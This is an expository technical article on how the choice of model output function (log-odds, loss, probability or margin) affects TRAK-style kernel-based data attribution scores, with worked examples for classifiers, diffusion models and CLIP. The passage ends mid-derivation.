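# Choosing the Model Output Function in Kernel-Based Data Attribution

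## What a model output function is and where it enters an attribution score

Data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the individual examples in its training set. An attribution method takes a trained model and one case, such as a photograph that an image classifier labels "cat", and gives every training example a score. A positive score means the example pushed the model towards that behaviour, and a negative score means it pushed the model away from it. People use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, curate training sets, and decide how to credit or pay whoever supplied the data.

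Before a data attribution method can compute a score, someone has to choose a single number to represent the model's behaviour. The scores then describe effects on that number only. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls it the model output function and writes it f(z; θ), where z is the example of interest and θ is the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Their method, also called TRAK, is the best-known kernel-based method. It replaces the network with a simpler model in which training examples affect a prediction only through a measure of similarity, the kernel.

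Let S = {z₁, …, zₙ} be the training set and θ*(S) the parameters that minimise the total training loss on S. An attribution method is a function τ(z, S) that returns n numbers, the i-th of which measures how important zᵢ was to the model output f(z; θ*(S)).

Other papers name or define f differently, but the idea is the same. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) call it an observable in *Under the Influence*. *Concept Influence* (2026) calls it a "behavior of interest" and requires only that it be differentiable. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) includes the whole training run in the function, which then maps a weight for each training example directly to the measurement on the query (the example of interest). Sindlinger and colleagues note that most earlier work uses the loss on the query as f, and they do the same.

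### One image, three candidate numbers

Suppose the classifier gives the correct class, "cat", a probability p of 0.9. The model output function f could be p itself, the loss −log p, which is 0.105, or the log-odds log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.20. All three come from a single run of the network on one image, and each depends only on p.

Probability, loss and log-odds give different measures of how much the training data mattered. If removing a batch of photographs from the training set lowers p, the probability of the correct class, from 0.99 to 0.95 on one image and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another, the change in probability is 0.04 for both. But the loss rises nearly twice as much on the second image (0.076 against 0.041), and the log-odds fall about ten times as much on the first (1.65 against 0.16). The sign also differs, because a helpful training example lowers the loss but raises the probability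 and log-odds.

The most direct score for a training example is the change in f from including it, f(z; θ*(S)) − f(z; θ*(S without zᵢ)), which *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) offers as the natural starting point. Computing it takes one retraining per training example, which is impractical for a large model. The score is also noisy, because initialisation and batch order vary between runs, so the same data can yield different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict the distribution of outputs over training runs instead. Leaving out one example can also miss the joint effect of a group. If the training set contains two near-identical photographs, removing either one may change f very little.

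### TRAK's score, term by term

TRAK estimates the effect of removal on a simpler stand-in for the network. From one trained model it computes

τ(z, S) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

which is a row of n scores. Written out for training example i alone, this is

τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · qᵢ.

The φ terms start from linearisation. Near the trained parameters θ*, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ (θ − θ*),

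where the gradient ∇f lists how much f would respond to a small nudge in each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in θ. So in place of a complicated function of an image there is now a linear model, and its input is the gradient. If two examples have similar gradients, then a parameter change that raises f on one of them raises it on the other as well. For a classifier with a suitable f, this linear model is a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a leave-one-out formula since 1981. Note that what gets linearised is f, so the quality of the approximation depends on the choice of f from the very first step.

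A gradient has one entry per parameter, so it has millions of entries or more. TRAK therefore uses a random Gaussian matrix P with k columns to project it to a much shorter vector, φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, up to a common scale, and the later steps use only these inner products. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The matrix Φ holds the projected gradients of all n training examples, one per row.

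ΦᵀΦ is the Gram matrix, the sum of φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples. Its inverse discounts directions in which the training set has large gradients. Suppose k = 2 and the Gram matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 2. The query has φ(z) = (1, 1), training example A has (2, 0), and training example B has (0, 1). The plain inner product with the query is 2 for A and 1 for B. After reweighting by the inverse, A gets 2/100 = 0.02 and B gets 1/2. Much of the training set shares the gradient direction that A has in common with the query, so removing A would barely change the fit, whereas few other examples could replace B.

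TRAK depends more on the Gram matrix than on any other term. Park and colleagues removed one term at a time on the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10 and measured how well the scores predicted the outputs of retrained models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full estimator reached 0.499, and removing the Gram matrix lowered that to 0.056.

Because of the Gram matrix, the score also does not depend on the units of f. If f becomes 10f, every φ grows tenfold and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ shrinks a hundredfold, so the product φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) is unchanged. The factors cancel only if they are the same for all examples, because a factor that varies between examples does more than rescale the Gram matrix and so changes the relative scores.

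The remaining part of the score is Q, a diagonal matrix with one weight qᵢ per training example. The weight comes from the chain rule, which makes the gradient of the training loss L on zᵢ equal to ∂L/∂f times ∇f(zᵢ). The second factor is φ(zᵢ) before projection. The first is a single number that measures how sensitive the loss on that example still is to the model output at the end of training. With log-odds as f, its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, so a training photograph with p = 0.99 has weight 0.01 and one with p = 0.4 has weight 0.6. The derivative is negative, but TRAK uses the positive value so that helpful examples score above zero. In the same experiment, dropping Q lowered the result from 0.499 to 0.391.

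The classical formula contains two more pieces that Park and colleagues left out. One is a denominator that corrects for each example's own leverage on the fit, and including it made no difference. The other is a diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which belongs inside the Gram matrix, and including it lowered the score to 0.403. That is slightly awkward for the theory, since the derivation calls for this term. TRAK had therefore already departed from its derivation on empirical grounds before anyone changed the output function.

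Finally, because training is random, TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the training set. It can then shrink the smallest scores to zero.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the error from each approximation step separately in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Linearisation adds much more, and its error can be of the same order of magnitude as the influence it estimates. It still preserves the gap between training examples that strongly influence the query and those that barely do, but not the exact ranking. Projection to k dimensions then narrows this gap, because it shrinks strong influences to about k/d of their size and weak ones only to about √(k/d), where d is the number of parameters. In a simulation with d = 200, the ratio of the 5th percentile of strong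 influences to the 95th percentile of weak ones was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 0.89 after projection to a quarter of the dimensions, which means that the two groups overlapped.

Their theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, but neural networks usually have more. Projection in practice is also far more severe than in that simulation. One diffusion experiment described below reduces 35.7 million parameters to 32,768 dimensions, less than 0.1% of the original number. Park and colleagues also found that increasing the projection dimension k beyond some point made the scores worse, perhaps because a smaller k acts as a regulariser. So it is unclear how much of the warning about projection applies in practice. The finding about linearisation seems more likely to apply, because Tong and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10.

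### Where a scalar has to be chosen

Choosing f can involve more than one decision, because a full attribution experiment uses a scalar in four places. TRAK's derivation uses the same function in three of them.

| Place | What it does | What TRAK's derivation puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output | The number read off retrained models when testing the scores | f |
| Feature function for the query | Its gradient gives φ(z) | f |
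| Feature function for the training examples | Its gradients give Φ and the Gram matrix | f |
| Training loss | Determines the parameters and, through ∂L/∂f, the weights in Q | Any L that is a convex function of f |

The algebra is less restrictive than the table suggests, because the training side and the query side can use different functions f, although using one for both is tidy. The derivation first estimates how far the parameters move when zᵢ leaves the training set, and that step involves only the training loss and the training-side features. The query's gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in output. The training-side features are therefore tied to the training loss, and the query's features are tied to the measured output.

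Influence functions, the older approach from robust statistics, compute the score as ∇f(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The output function f is on the query side and the loss L is on the training side, so a user can change f without changing the training side. Sindlinger and colleagues do this when they take a training sentence's influence on a grammatical test sentence and subtract its influence on an ungrammatical counterpart. Apart from a normalisation step, this is equivalent to using the difference between the two test sentences' losses as the output function.

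In practice, methods can also depart from what the derivation requires. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept the training loss as the measured output but built φ, for both the query and the training examples, from a different scalar. They also set every weight in Q to 1. This variant, which they named D-TRAK, has no theoretical justification, but it predicted the outputs of retrained models better than the version that follows the derivation. The paper prints the measured output and the training objective in bold to distinguish them from the functions inside the attribution formula. This distinction is useful because "the output function" in a paper may mean either the quantity a score predicts or the quantity whose gradient is used to compute the score, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

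### Testing scores by retraining

The usual test of whether one scalar is a better choice than another is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Good attribution scores should predict what happens when the training set changes. To compute the LDS, one draws m random subsets of S, all the same size, and trains a model on each. For a query z, the measured output for subset Sⱼ is f(z; θ*(Sⱼ)), and the predicted output is the sum of the scores of the examples in Sⱼ. The LDS for z is the Spearman rank correlation between the m measured outputs and the m predictions, and the LDS for a test set is the average over its queries. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses the same definition.

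A toy case shows the arithmetic. Three training examples a, b and c have scores 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 for some image, and retraining on four subsets gives the outputs below. (Three examples do not offer four subsets of equal size, so this toy mixes sizes.)

| Subset | Sum of scores | Log-odds after retraining | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| a, c | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
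| b | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| b, c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

From highest to lowest, the order of the subsets is ab, ac, b, bc by prediction and ab, b, ac, bc by measured log-odds. The ranks of ac and b each differ by one, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·15) = 0.8.

In the last two columns, probability puts the four subsets in the same order as log-odds does, and loss puts them in the reverse order. LDS uses only ranks, so it is 0.8 for all three measured outputs once the scores for the loss have their sign flipped. LDS also never compares one image with another, so it isn't affected by the disagreement in the earlier example about which image's prediction worsened more. For a classifier with one retrained model per subset, the choice among these three outputs can therefore change the LDS only through the feature function.

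Averaging weakens this a little. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged the five outputs. The order of these averages can depend on whether the outputs are probabilities or log-odds. For example, two runs with p = 0.5 and p = 0.999 have a lower mean probability than two runs at p = 0.9 (0.75 against 0.9) but a higher mean log-odds (3.45 against 2.20). When the outputs are less extreme, the two orders should mostly agree.

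LDS values in real experiments are far below 0.8. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 models reached 0.271, compared with 0.037 for influence functions and 0.056 for TracIn, which compares raw gradients without a Gram matrix. Datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models, reached 0.199 with 5,000 such models. They can overtake TRAK, but only with much more computation.

The other common check is the removal test, which removes the highest-scoring training examples for one query, retrains the model, and measures how much the output changes. Zheng and colleagues remove the top 1,000 images, retrain the image generator, and compare the pictures generated from the same random seed before and after. As a control, they remove 1,000 images at random. This test is closer than LDS to what a user usually wants to know. However, it tests only the highest-scoring examples and requires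 retraining for each query, whereas the 500 models behind an LDS experiment can be reused for every query in the test set (2,000 in Park and colleagues' case). If TRAK mainly preserves the gap between strong and negligible influences, as Tong and colleagues argue, it should do well on removal even where its individual scores are poor.

The output measured in a removal test also tends to differ from the feature function, and this difference gets little notice. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, they computed the scores from a log-odds-like function but measured the drop in cosine similarity between the target image and its caption.

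### The extra choices in a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they make the choice of scalar harder because they have no correct class and hence no log-odds. Training starts from a clean image x. It draws a timestep t between 1 and T (often 1,000) and an array ε of Gaussian noise, and mixes the two into a noised image

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

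The schedule ᾱ_t falls as t grows, so a larger timestep means more noise. The network takes x_t and t and returns ε_θ(x_t, t), a prediction of the added noise ε. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this prediction is an array of 3,072 numbers. The usual training loss, called the simple loss, is the squared difference between the added and predicted noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over t and ε.

No one can compute that average exactly, so attribution has to sample it as well. Zheng and colleagues used evenly spaced timesteps with one draw of noise at each. With the simple loss as the output function, TRAK's LDS on held-out images from the two-class version of CIFAR-10 rose from 0.107 with 10 timesteps to 0.195 with 100 and 0.224 with 1,000. Each timestep requires another gradient for every image, and they call a thousand gradients per image unrealistic. Results also vary randomly between training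 runs, so they average three retrained models per subset.

If the simple loss is both the training loss and f, then ∂L/∂f equals 1 for every image, so Q drops out and the score is just Gram-weighted gradient similarity. But the simple loss is only one way to reduce 3,072 numbers to one. The squared-norm output, for instance, is the mean squared length of the noise prediction, without comparing it to ε. Two models can have the same simple loss but different squared norms, or the same squared norm but different simple losses. The two outputs may therefore rank retrained models differently, which probability, loss and log-odds cannot do for a single classifier image. This means the choice of output matters for diffusion models too.

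## Image classifiers: log-odds or loss

For classifiers, Park and colleagues chose the log-odds of the correct class as the output function, rather than the loss that training minimises, for two reasons. With log-odds, the linearised network becomes a logistic regression. Earlier work had also found that log-odds, or something close to them, change almost linearly as examples are added to or removed from the training set. It helps to treat linearity in the parameters and linearity in the data separately, because the loss fails each in a different way.

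### From cross-entropy to logistic regression

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single example is L = −log p. If f = log(p/(1−p)), then p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and so

L = −log p = log(1 + e^(−f)).

This is the loss function of logistic regression. In ordinary logistic regression f is a linear function of the input, and in a network it is not, but TRAK's first-order expansion makes it linear in the parameters. Write gᵢ for the gradient ∇f(zᵢ; θ*) and bᵢ for the constant f(zᵢ; θ*) − gᵢᵀθ*. Training the linearised network then means choosing θ to minimise

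Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−(gᵢᵀθ + bᵢ))).

The gradients replace the inputs, and each example has a fixed offset bᵢ. Every example has the label 1 because f already measures the evidence for whichever class is correct.

The leave-one-out formula follows from a single Newton step. Example i contributes −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ to the gradient of the total loss, and at the minimum these contributions add up to zero. Deleting example i therefore leaves a gradient of (1 − pᵢ)gᵢ. A Newton step divides this by the curvature H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)gⱼgⱼᵀ, which moves the parameters by −H⁻¹gᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the query's output falls by about

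g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Removing example i from H as well produces the leverage denominator, which TRAK omits. The factor p(1 − p) inside H is the second derivative of log(1 + e^(−f)). These factors form the diagonal matrix that Park and colleagues call R, which TRAK also omits.

With more than two classes there was another way to get to logistic regression, which is to treat each pair of classes as its own binary problem. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so that would mean about a million problems. Log-odds need only one, "the correct class or any other", but they require a label for the query too. They also leave some curvature behind. In terms of the logits u, the log-odds of class y are

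f = u_y − log Σ_{j≠y} e^(u_j),

and the second term is not linear in θ even when every logit is. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Tong and colleagues used a model of exactly this type, a multinomial logistic regression with 1,800 parameters on randomly projected pixels. Since its logits are linear in the parameters, any linearisation error there must arise between the logits and the output. A deep network adds its own nonlinearity on top.

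### Margins and datamodels

The evidence for linearity in the data comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). A datamodel is a linear regression for one image. It predicts the output of a model trained on a random subset of the training examples, using zeros and ones that mark which examples were in the subset. Ilyas and colleagues fitted it by least squares, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Least squares depends on the output's actual values, not just their order, so the choice of output mattered more for their fit than it does for a rank correlation.

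They first tried correctness, which is 1 if the retrained model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. For over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, correctness was the same across all the models they trained, so there was no variation to regress on. They chose among the continuous outputs with a normality test. They trained 200 models on the same random training subset and tested whether each test image's 200 outputs looked normally distributed. The test rejected normality on almost every image for correctness, probability and loss. Only the correct-class margin, which is the correct logit minus the highest incorrect logit, passed.

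The loss's failure is unsurprising because, when a model is confident, the loss is close to e^(−f), where f is the log-odds. If f is normally distributed across runs, the loss is roughly log-normal, with a long tail of high-loss runs.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, neither necessary nor sufficient for a good regression. It also measures only the noise between runs on one fixed subset, whereas a datamodel has to predict differences between subsets. The regression results are better evidence. Datamodels fitted on 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on half the data, predicted margins on new subsets almost perfectly when compared with averages over 100 retrainings. Part of that fit comes from pooling many images, since some have high margins whatever the subset, but the linear relation also held within each of the three images they plotted individually.

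The margin is close to the log-odds but not equal to them. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, "dog" 0.06, and the other eight classes a total of 0.04. The margin is log(0.9/0.06) = 2.71, and the log-odds are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The margin is never smaller than the log-odds. They are equal when there are two classes, and with ten classes they differ by at most log 9, or 2.20.

The difference between the margin and the log-odds can change the order of retrained models, which switching between loss, probability and log-odds cannot do. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while a second gives it 0.6 and puts the remaining 0.4 on one other class. The margin is higher for the first model (2.20 against 0.41), but the log-odds are higher for the second (0.41 against 0). The margin also doesn't determine the cross-entropy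 when there are more than two classes, so the reduction to logistic regression would fail if the margin were the output. Park and colleagues treat the margin as an approximation to their own output, the log-odds, and the datamodel results support log-odds only to the extent that the approximation holds.

### Why log-odds might be linear in the data

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, tried to explain why linear datamodels work. They included each training example in the subset independently with probability r, and treated the trained model's output as a function of the subset. Any such function is the sum of a constant and a term for each single example, each pair, each triple and so on. With proper scaling, these terms are uncorrelated over random subsets, so the best linear datamodel consists of the constant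 and the single-example terms. Its weight on example i is the average effect of adding that example, and its squared error is the total squared size of the terms for pairs and larger groups.

Noise stability offers an argument for why the interaction terms should be small. To measure it, one trains a model on a random training set and another on a partly resampled version of that set, then averages the product of their outputs over many such pairs. Dividing this by the average squared output gives the stability, h. If ρ is the correlation between membership in the two sets, the share of the output that a linear datamodel misses is at most (1 − h)/(1 − ρ²). With h = 0.9 and a small ρ, this bound is about 10%. Saunshi and colleagues estimated stability and linear error for the margins of 1,000 test images. Stability exceeded 0.9 for about 44% of the images, and almost half had an estimated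 linear error below 10%.

These percentages make the linear fit look better than it is, because the average squared output includes the square of the mean. For an image whose margin averages 8 and varies by about 1 between subsets, the average squared margin is about 65, of which 64 comes from the mean. The linear error would therefore be under 2% even if all the variation came from interactions. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures only the variation. The contribution of the mean may partly explain why the best fits were on images that models get confidently right or wrong, and the worst on images near the decision boundary.

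The stability argument doesn't favor log-odds either. Saunshi and colleagues motivate it by saying that test loss should not change much between two large overlapping training sets, which supports using the loss as much as the log-odds. A later example of theirs does distinguish the two outputs. It builds on earlier findings that a network often classifies an unusual image correctly only if it has seen enough similar ones. They model the probability of the correct class as a sigmoid of the share of similar images in the training set, where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

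For example, suppose ten training images resemble the test image and the log-odds are 20(p − 0.5), where p is the share of those ten images present in the training set.

| Similar images present | Log-odds | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

Removing one image lowers the log-odds by 2 and removing five lowers them by 10, so group effects are exactly the sums of individual effects. Removing one image adds 0.00029 to the loss, but removing five adds 0.693, about 2,400 times as much. Anyone who measured single removals with the loss would conclude that the ten images hardly matter. Once the model is wrong, the loss becomes nearly linear in the log-odds f, because −log p is close to −f. The loss therefore saturates on only one side, while probability saturates on both.

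Saunshi and colleagues also prove a bound for the limit in which the sigmoid becomes a sharp threshold at one half. For the probability output, the effect of removing m similar images is at least (2(1 − r))^(1−m)/m times the sum of their individual effects. With r = 0.75 and m = 10, this factor is about 51. The bound requires r above 0.5, and at r = 0.5 the factor falls to 1/m, which is no constraint. Most LDS experiments train on half the data (r = 0.5), so the result is more relevant to removal tests, which take examples out of a nearly complete training set.

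The example shows that log-odds can be additive when probability is far from additive. It is not evidence that trained networks behave this way, because its log-odds are linear by construction. The datamodel fits are the main reason to think that they roughly do.

Park and colleagues warn that if an output is not close to linear in the training examples, no attribution method can reach a high LDS. But the LDS compares only ranks, so in the example above correct attribution scores would give an LDS of 1 for any of the three outputs. Saturation lowers a rank correlation only in combination with something else, such as averaging over runs. It does much more harm to least-squares regression and to formulas that extrapolate from small changes to large ones.

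### Putting the loss in place of log-odds

Suppose now that f is the loss everywhere in TRAK's formula. By the chain rule,

∇L = −(1 − p)∇f,

where f on the right is still the log-odds. The two gradients of an example point along the same line and differ only in length and sign. Write φ for the projected log-odds gradient, as before. The training-side weight becomes 1, since the derivative of the loss with respect to itself is 1, but each training gradient now carries its own factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is what the weight used to supply. The two scores are

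log-odds: φ(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

loss: (1 − p_z) · φ(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)² φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ).

For one model and one query, the new factor 1 − p_z is the same for all training examples, so it cannot affect their ranking or the LDS. The remaining change is in the Gram matrix, where each training example now has a weight of (1 − p)².

| p | Log-odds | Loss | Gram weight in TRAK | Gram weight in the classical formula, p(1−p) | Gram weight with the loss, (1−p)² |
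|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0101 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

With the loss, a single training image at p = 0.5 has as much weight as 2,500 images at 0.99, or 250,000 at 0.999. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if a network fitted one of them to 0.5 and the rest to 0.999, that one image would have five times the weight of all the others combined.

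A simple example with non-overlapping gradients shows how the choice affects the scores. Suppose 100 training images have φ = (1, 0) and p = 0.99, another 100 have φ = (0, 1) and p = 0.5, and the query has φ = (1, 1). With log-odds, both diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are 100, so a confident image scores 0.01/100 = 0.0001 and an uncertain one scores 0.5/100 = 0.005. With the loss, the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 25, so the scores, leaving out the query's factor, are 0.01/0.01 = 1 and 0.5/25 = 0.02. The uncertain images therefore score 50 times as high as the confident ones under log-odds, and the confident images score 50 times as high under the loss. The classical formula for logistic regression gives 0.0101 for the confident images and 0.02 for the uncertain ones, a ratio of about 2, so the two choices depart from it in opposite directions. In a real network the gradients overlap,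 and the effect will be less clean.

How TRAK builds its ensemble probably makes this worse. Each model trains on a random half of the data, but the algorithm computes gradients for all n examples, including the half left out of training. Ilyas and colleagues report 89.61% test accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks trained on half the data, with the same architecture that Park and colleagues use. At that rate, the model misclassifies about 2,600 of the 25,000 left-out images. Each of these has p of at most 0.5 and hence a weight of at least 0.25, so their total weight is at least 650. The 25,000 training images have a total weight of 2.5 if they are all at p = 0.99. The Gram matrix would then come mostly from left-out images that the model misclassifies. A few thousand images also cannot span 20,000 dimensions, so the matrix's inverse would be very large in the remaining directions.

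When TRAK averages over several models, the factor 1 − p_z is no longer a constant, because p_z varies between models. If one model gives the query's correct class 0.5 and another gives it 0.99, the factors are 0.5 and 0.01, and the second model contributes little to the average. This is partly justified, since the loss of a model at p = 0.99 is insensitive to small changes. But it makes the ensemble effectively smaller, and TRAK depends heavily on ensemble size. On the cat-and-dog subset of CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five.

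The other difference is in how the training-side weights, 1 − pᵢ, are averaged over models. With log-odds, TRAK averages them separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages. With the loss, 1 − pᵢ is inside the gradient, so it can't be averaged separately.

The points above concern the feature function. Changing the measured output from log-odds to loss matters far less, because it only reverses the ranking of retrained models unless one averages over seeds first. In the earlier example, the runs at p = 0.5 and p = 0.999 had higher mean log-odds than the two runs at 0.9, but also higher mean loss (0.347 against 0.105), so the two outputs disagree about which subset produced the better model. This happens because one bad run dominates the mean loss, while a very good run can offset it in the mean log-odds.

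### How much to linearise

Park and colleagues generally advise linearising as much of the model output as possible with respect to θ, "but not too much". At one extreme, f does not depend on θ, so nothing is linearised and the Newton step has to handle the whole nonlinear network. They regard this as essentially what influence functions based on the full Hessian do. At the other extreme, f = L, and they write that this does not work well because the loss is highly nonlinear in θ.

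The log-odds f are an intermediate quantity between the parameters θ and the loss, log(1 + e^(−f)). Using f as the output linearises the network only up to f and leaves this curved function outside the approximation. Linearising the loss instead would cause error even if f were perfectly linear in θ. For example, suppose retraining lowers the log-odds of an example with p = 0.99 from 4.60 to 0. A linear approximation of the loss predicts 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.60 = 0.056, but the true loss is 0.693. If retraining raised the log-odds by the same amount, the approximation would predict a loss of −0.036, which is impossible because cross-entropy can't be negative.

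On the query side, an error of this sort changes only the size of the predicted effect. It is more serious on the training side, because a linearised loss has no minimum. A sum of linear functions of θ is also linear, so moving θ far enough in the right direction makes it arbitrarily low. In the leave-one-out formula, the entries of R are the second derivatives of L with respect to f. These are all zero when f = L, so there is no curvature matrix to invert. Park and colleagues state that their derivation covers any training loss that is a convex function of f. The loss meets this condition when f = L, but only trivially, because it is then linear in f. TRAK gives an answer with f = L only because it drops R for empirical reasons. Park and colleagues suggest that restoring R might help outside classification, but this cannot help when f = L, because R is then zero.

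The Gram matrix of loss gradients, which statisticians call the empirical Fisher matrix, can be justified differently, because under the right conditions it approximates the curvature H. In a two-class problem, take an example whose label has probability p under the model. If labels were drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, the example would have that label with probability p and a weight of (1 − p)², and the opposite label with probability 1 − p and a weight of p². The average weight would be p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is the weight in the classical formula.

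At p = 0.99, however, 99% of that average comes from the rare cases in which the label differs from the model's prediction. Almost no such cases remain once a network has fitted its training set, so the weights for its training examples are about a hundred times too small at p = 0.99 and a thousand times too small at p = 0.999. The loss should therefore be less harmful for models that fit their training data loosely. Tong and colleagues' linear classifier, with a training accuracy of 39.78%, is one such model, so its results are not a good guide to networks that fit nearly every training image.

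### What the experiments show

Park and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the switch from log-odds to loss, but their ablation of TRAK's terms comes close. The table adds the remaining variants to those given earlier. All use the cat-and-dog subset, 2,000 projected dimensions and log-odds.

| Variant of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| As used | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With R and the leverage denominator (the classical formula) | 0.430 |
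| Training-side weights averaged together with the other terms | 0.416 |
| With R only | 0.403 |
| Without the training-side weights | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse Gram matrix | 0.056 |

The changes in two of these rows resemble the effects of using the loss. R gives confident examples a weight of p(1 − p) in the Gram matrix, which lowered the score by 0.096. The loss gives them a much smaller weight, (1 − p)². It also forces the training-side factor to be averaged with everything else, which by itself lowered the score by 0.083. If these effects carry over, TRAK with the loss would score below 0.4 on this dataset. However, the two drops may not add up, and R could lower the score for a reason that does not apply to the loss.

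The ablation also partly contradicts the paper's main text, which says that R and the leverage denominator have little effect. The denominator did have little effect, but including R reduced the score by about a fifth. That is roughly as much as removing the training-side weights, whose benefit Park and colleagues describe as substantial. The full classical formula, which is the one the theory supports, reached only 0.430, so agreement with logistic regression cannot fully explain TRAK's results, even in the setting it was designed for. Some reweighting of gradient directions is essential, but the weights of individual examples within the Gram matrix seem to be a tuning choice.

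As for the loss itself, there is a claim but no number. Zheng and colleagues write that Park and colleagues found loss gradients worse than log-odds gradients even when the loss was also the measured output. They give no figures. Park and colleagues' appendix has only the remark that f = L does not work well, and their ablations vary the projection, the ensemble, the terms of the formula and the kernel, but not the output function. (Zheng and colleagues write TRAK's output as log(exp(L) − 1). Since exp(L) = 1/p, this is log((1 − p)/p), the log-odds with the sign reversed. With that sign the derivative of the loss is 1 − p, so TRAK's positive weights come out without any adjustment.)

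For a classifier, the finding is less strange than Zheng and colleagues suggest. They call it counter-intuitive because the gradient of the loss ought to be the best guide to the loss. But with one model, the query's loss gradient and log-odds gradient are parallel, so they contain the same information. Measuring the loss instead of the log-odds only reverses the ranking of the retrained models, apart from the effect of averaging. So if log-odds gradients predict log-odds better, they should also predict the loss better, by nearly the same amount. The difference has to come from the Gram matrix and the ensemble, not from a mismatch between the output used to compute the scores and the output measured in the test.

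More recent work has used the loss without testing it against log-odds. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether TRAK scores from a small network can predict how a much larger one responds to its training data, using the loss as the measured output. On ImageNet their LDS peaked at about 0.21 and was still 0.19 when the small network was a thousandth of the size of the large one. Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.188 on ImageNet with log-odds. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the argument that the choice of measured output hardly matters here. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low values to the limits of current estimators and to randomness in training.

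Anyone who has already run TRAK on a classifier could compare the two feature functions directly with little extra compute and no retraining. They would need only the projected log-odds gradients and the probabilities, because multiplying each gradient by 1 − p gives the loss gradient up to its sign.

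## CLIP and language models: adding up many outputs

An image classifier makes one prediction per example, while CLIP makes two for every image and caption, and a language model makes one for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of these predictions to get a single number. Unlike a classifier's log-odds, this sum is not enough to determine the training loss, although they present the method as a return to the classifier case.

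### CLIP as two matching problems

CLIP's training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together. Each training step takes a batch of n pairs and computes a similarity S_ij between every image i and every caption j. A softmax over the n captions gives the probability p₁ that image i goes with its own caption. A softmax over the n images gives the probability p₂ that caption i goes with its own image. The loss for the pair is −log p₁ − log p₂, and the output function is

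f = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + log(p₂/(1 − p₂)).

Park and colleagues then rewrite f in terms of the similarities, and the rewritten formula contains an error. Since 1/p₁ = Σⱼ exp(S_ij − S_ii), and the term with j = i equals 1, the log-odds should be

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) = −log Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij − S_ii).

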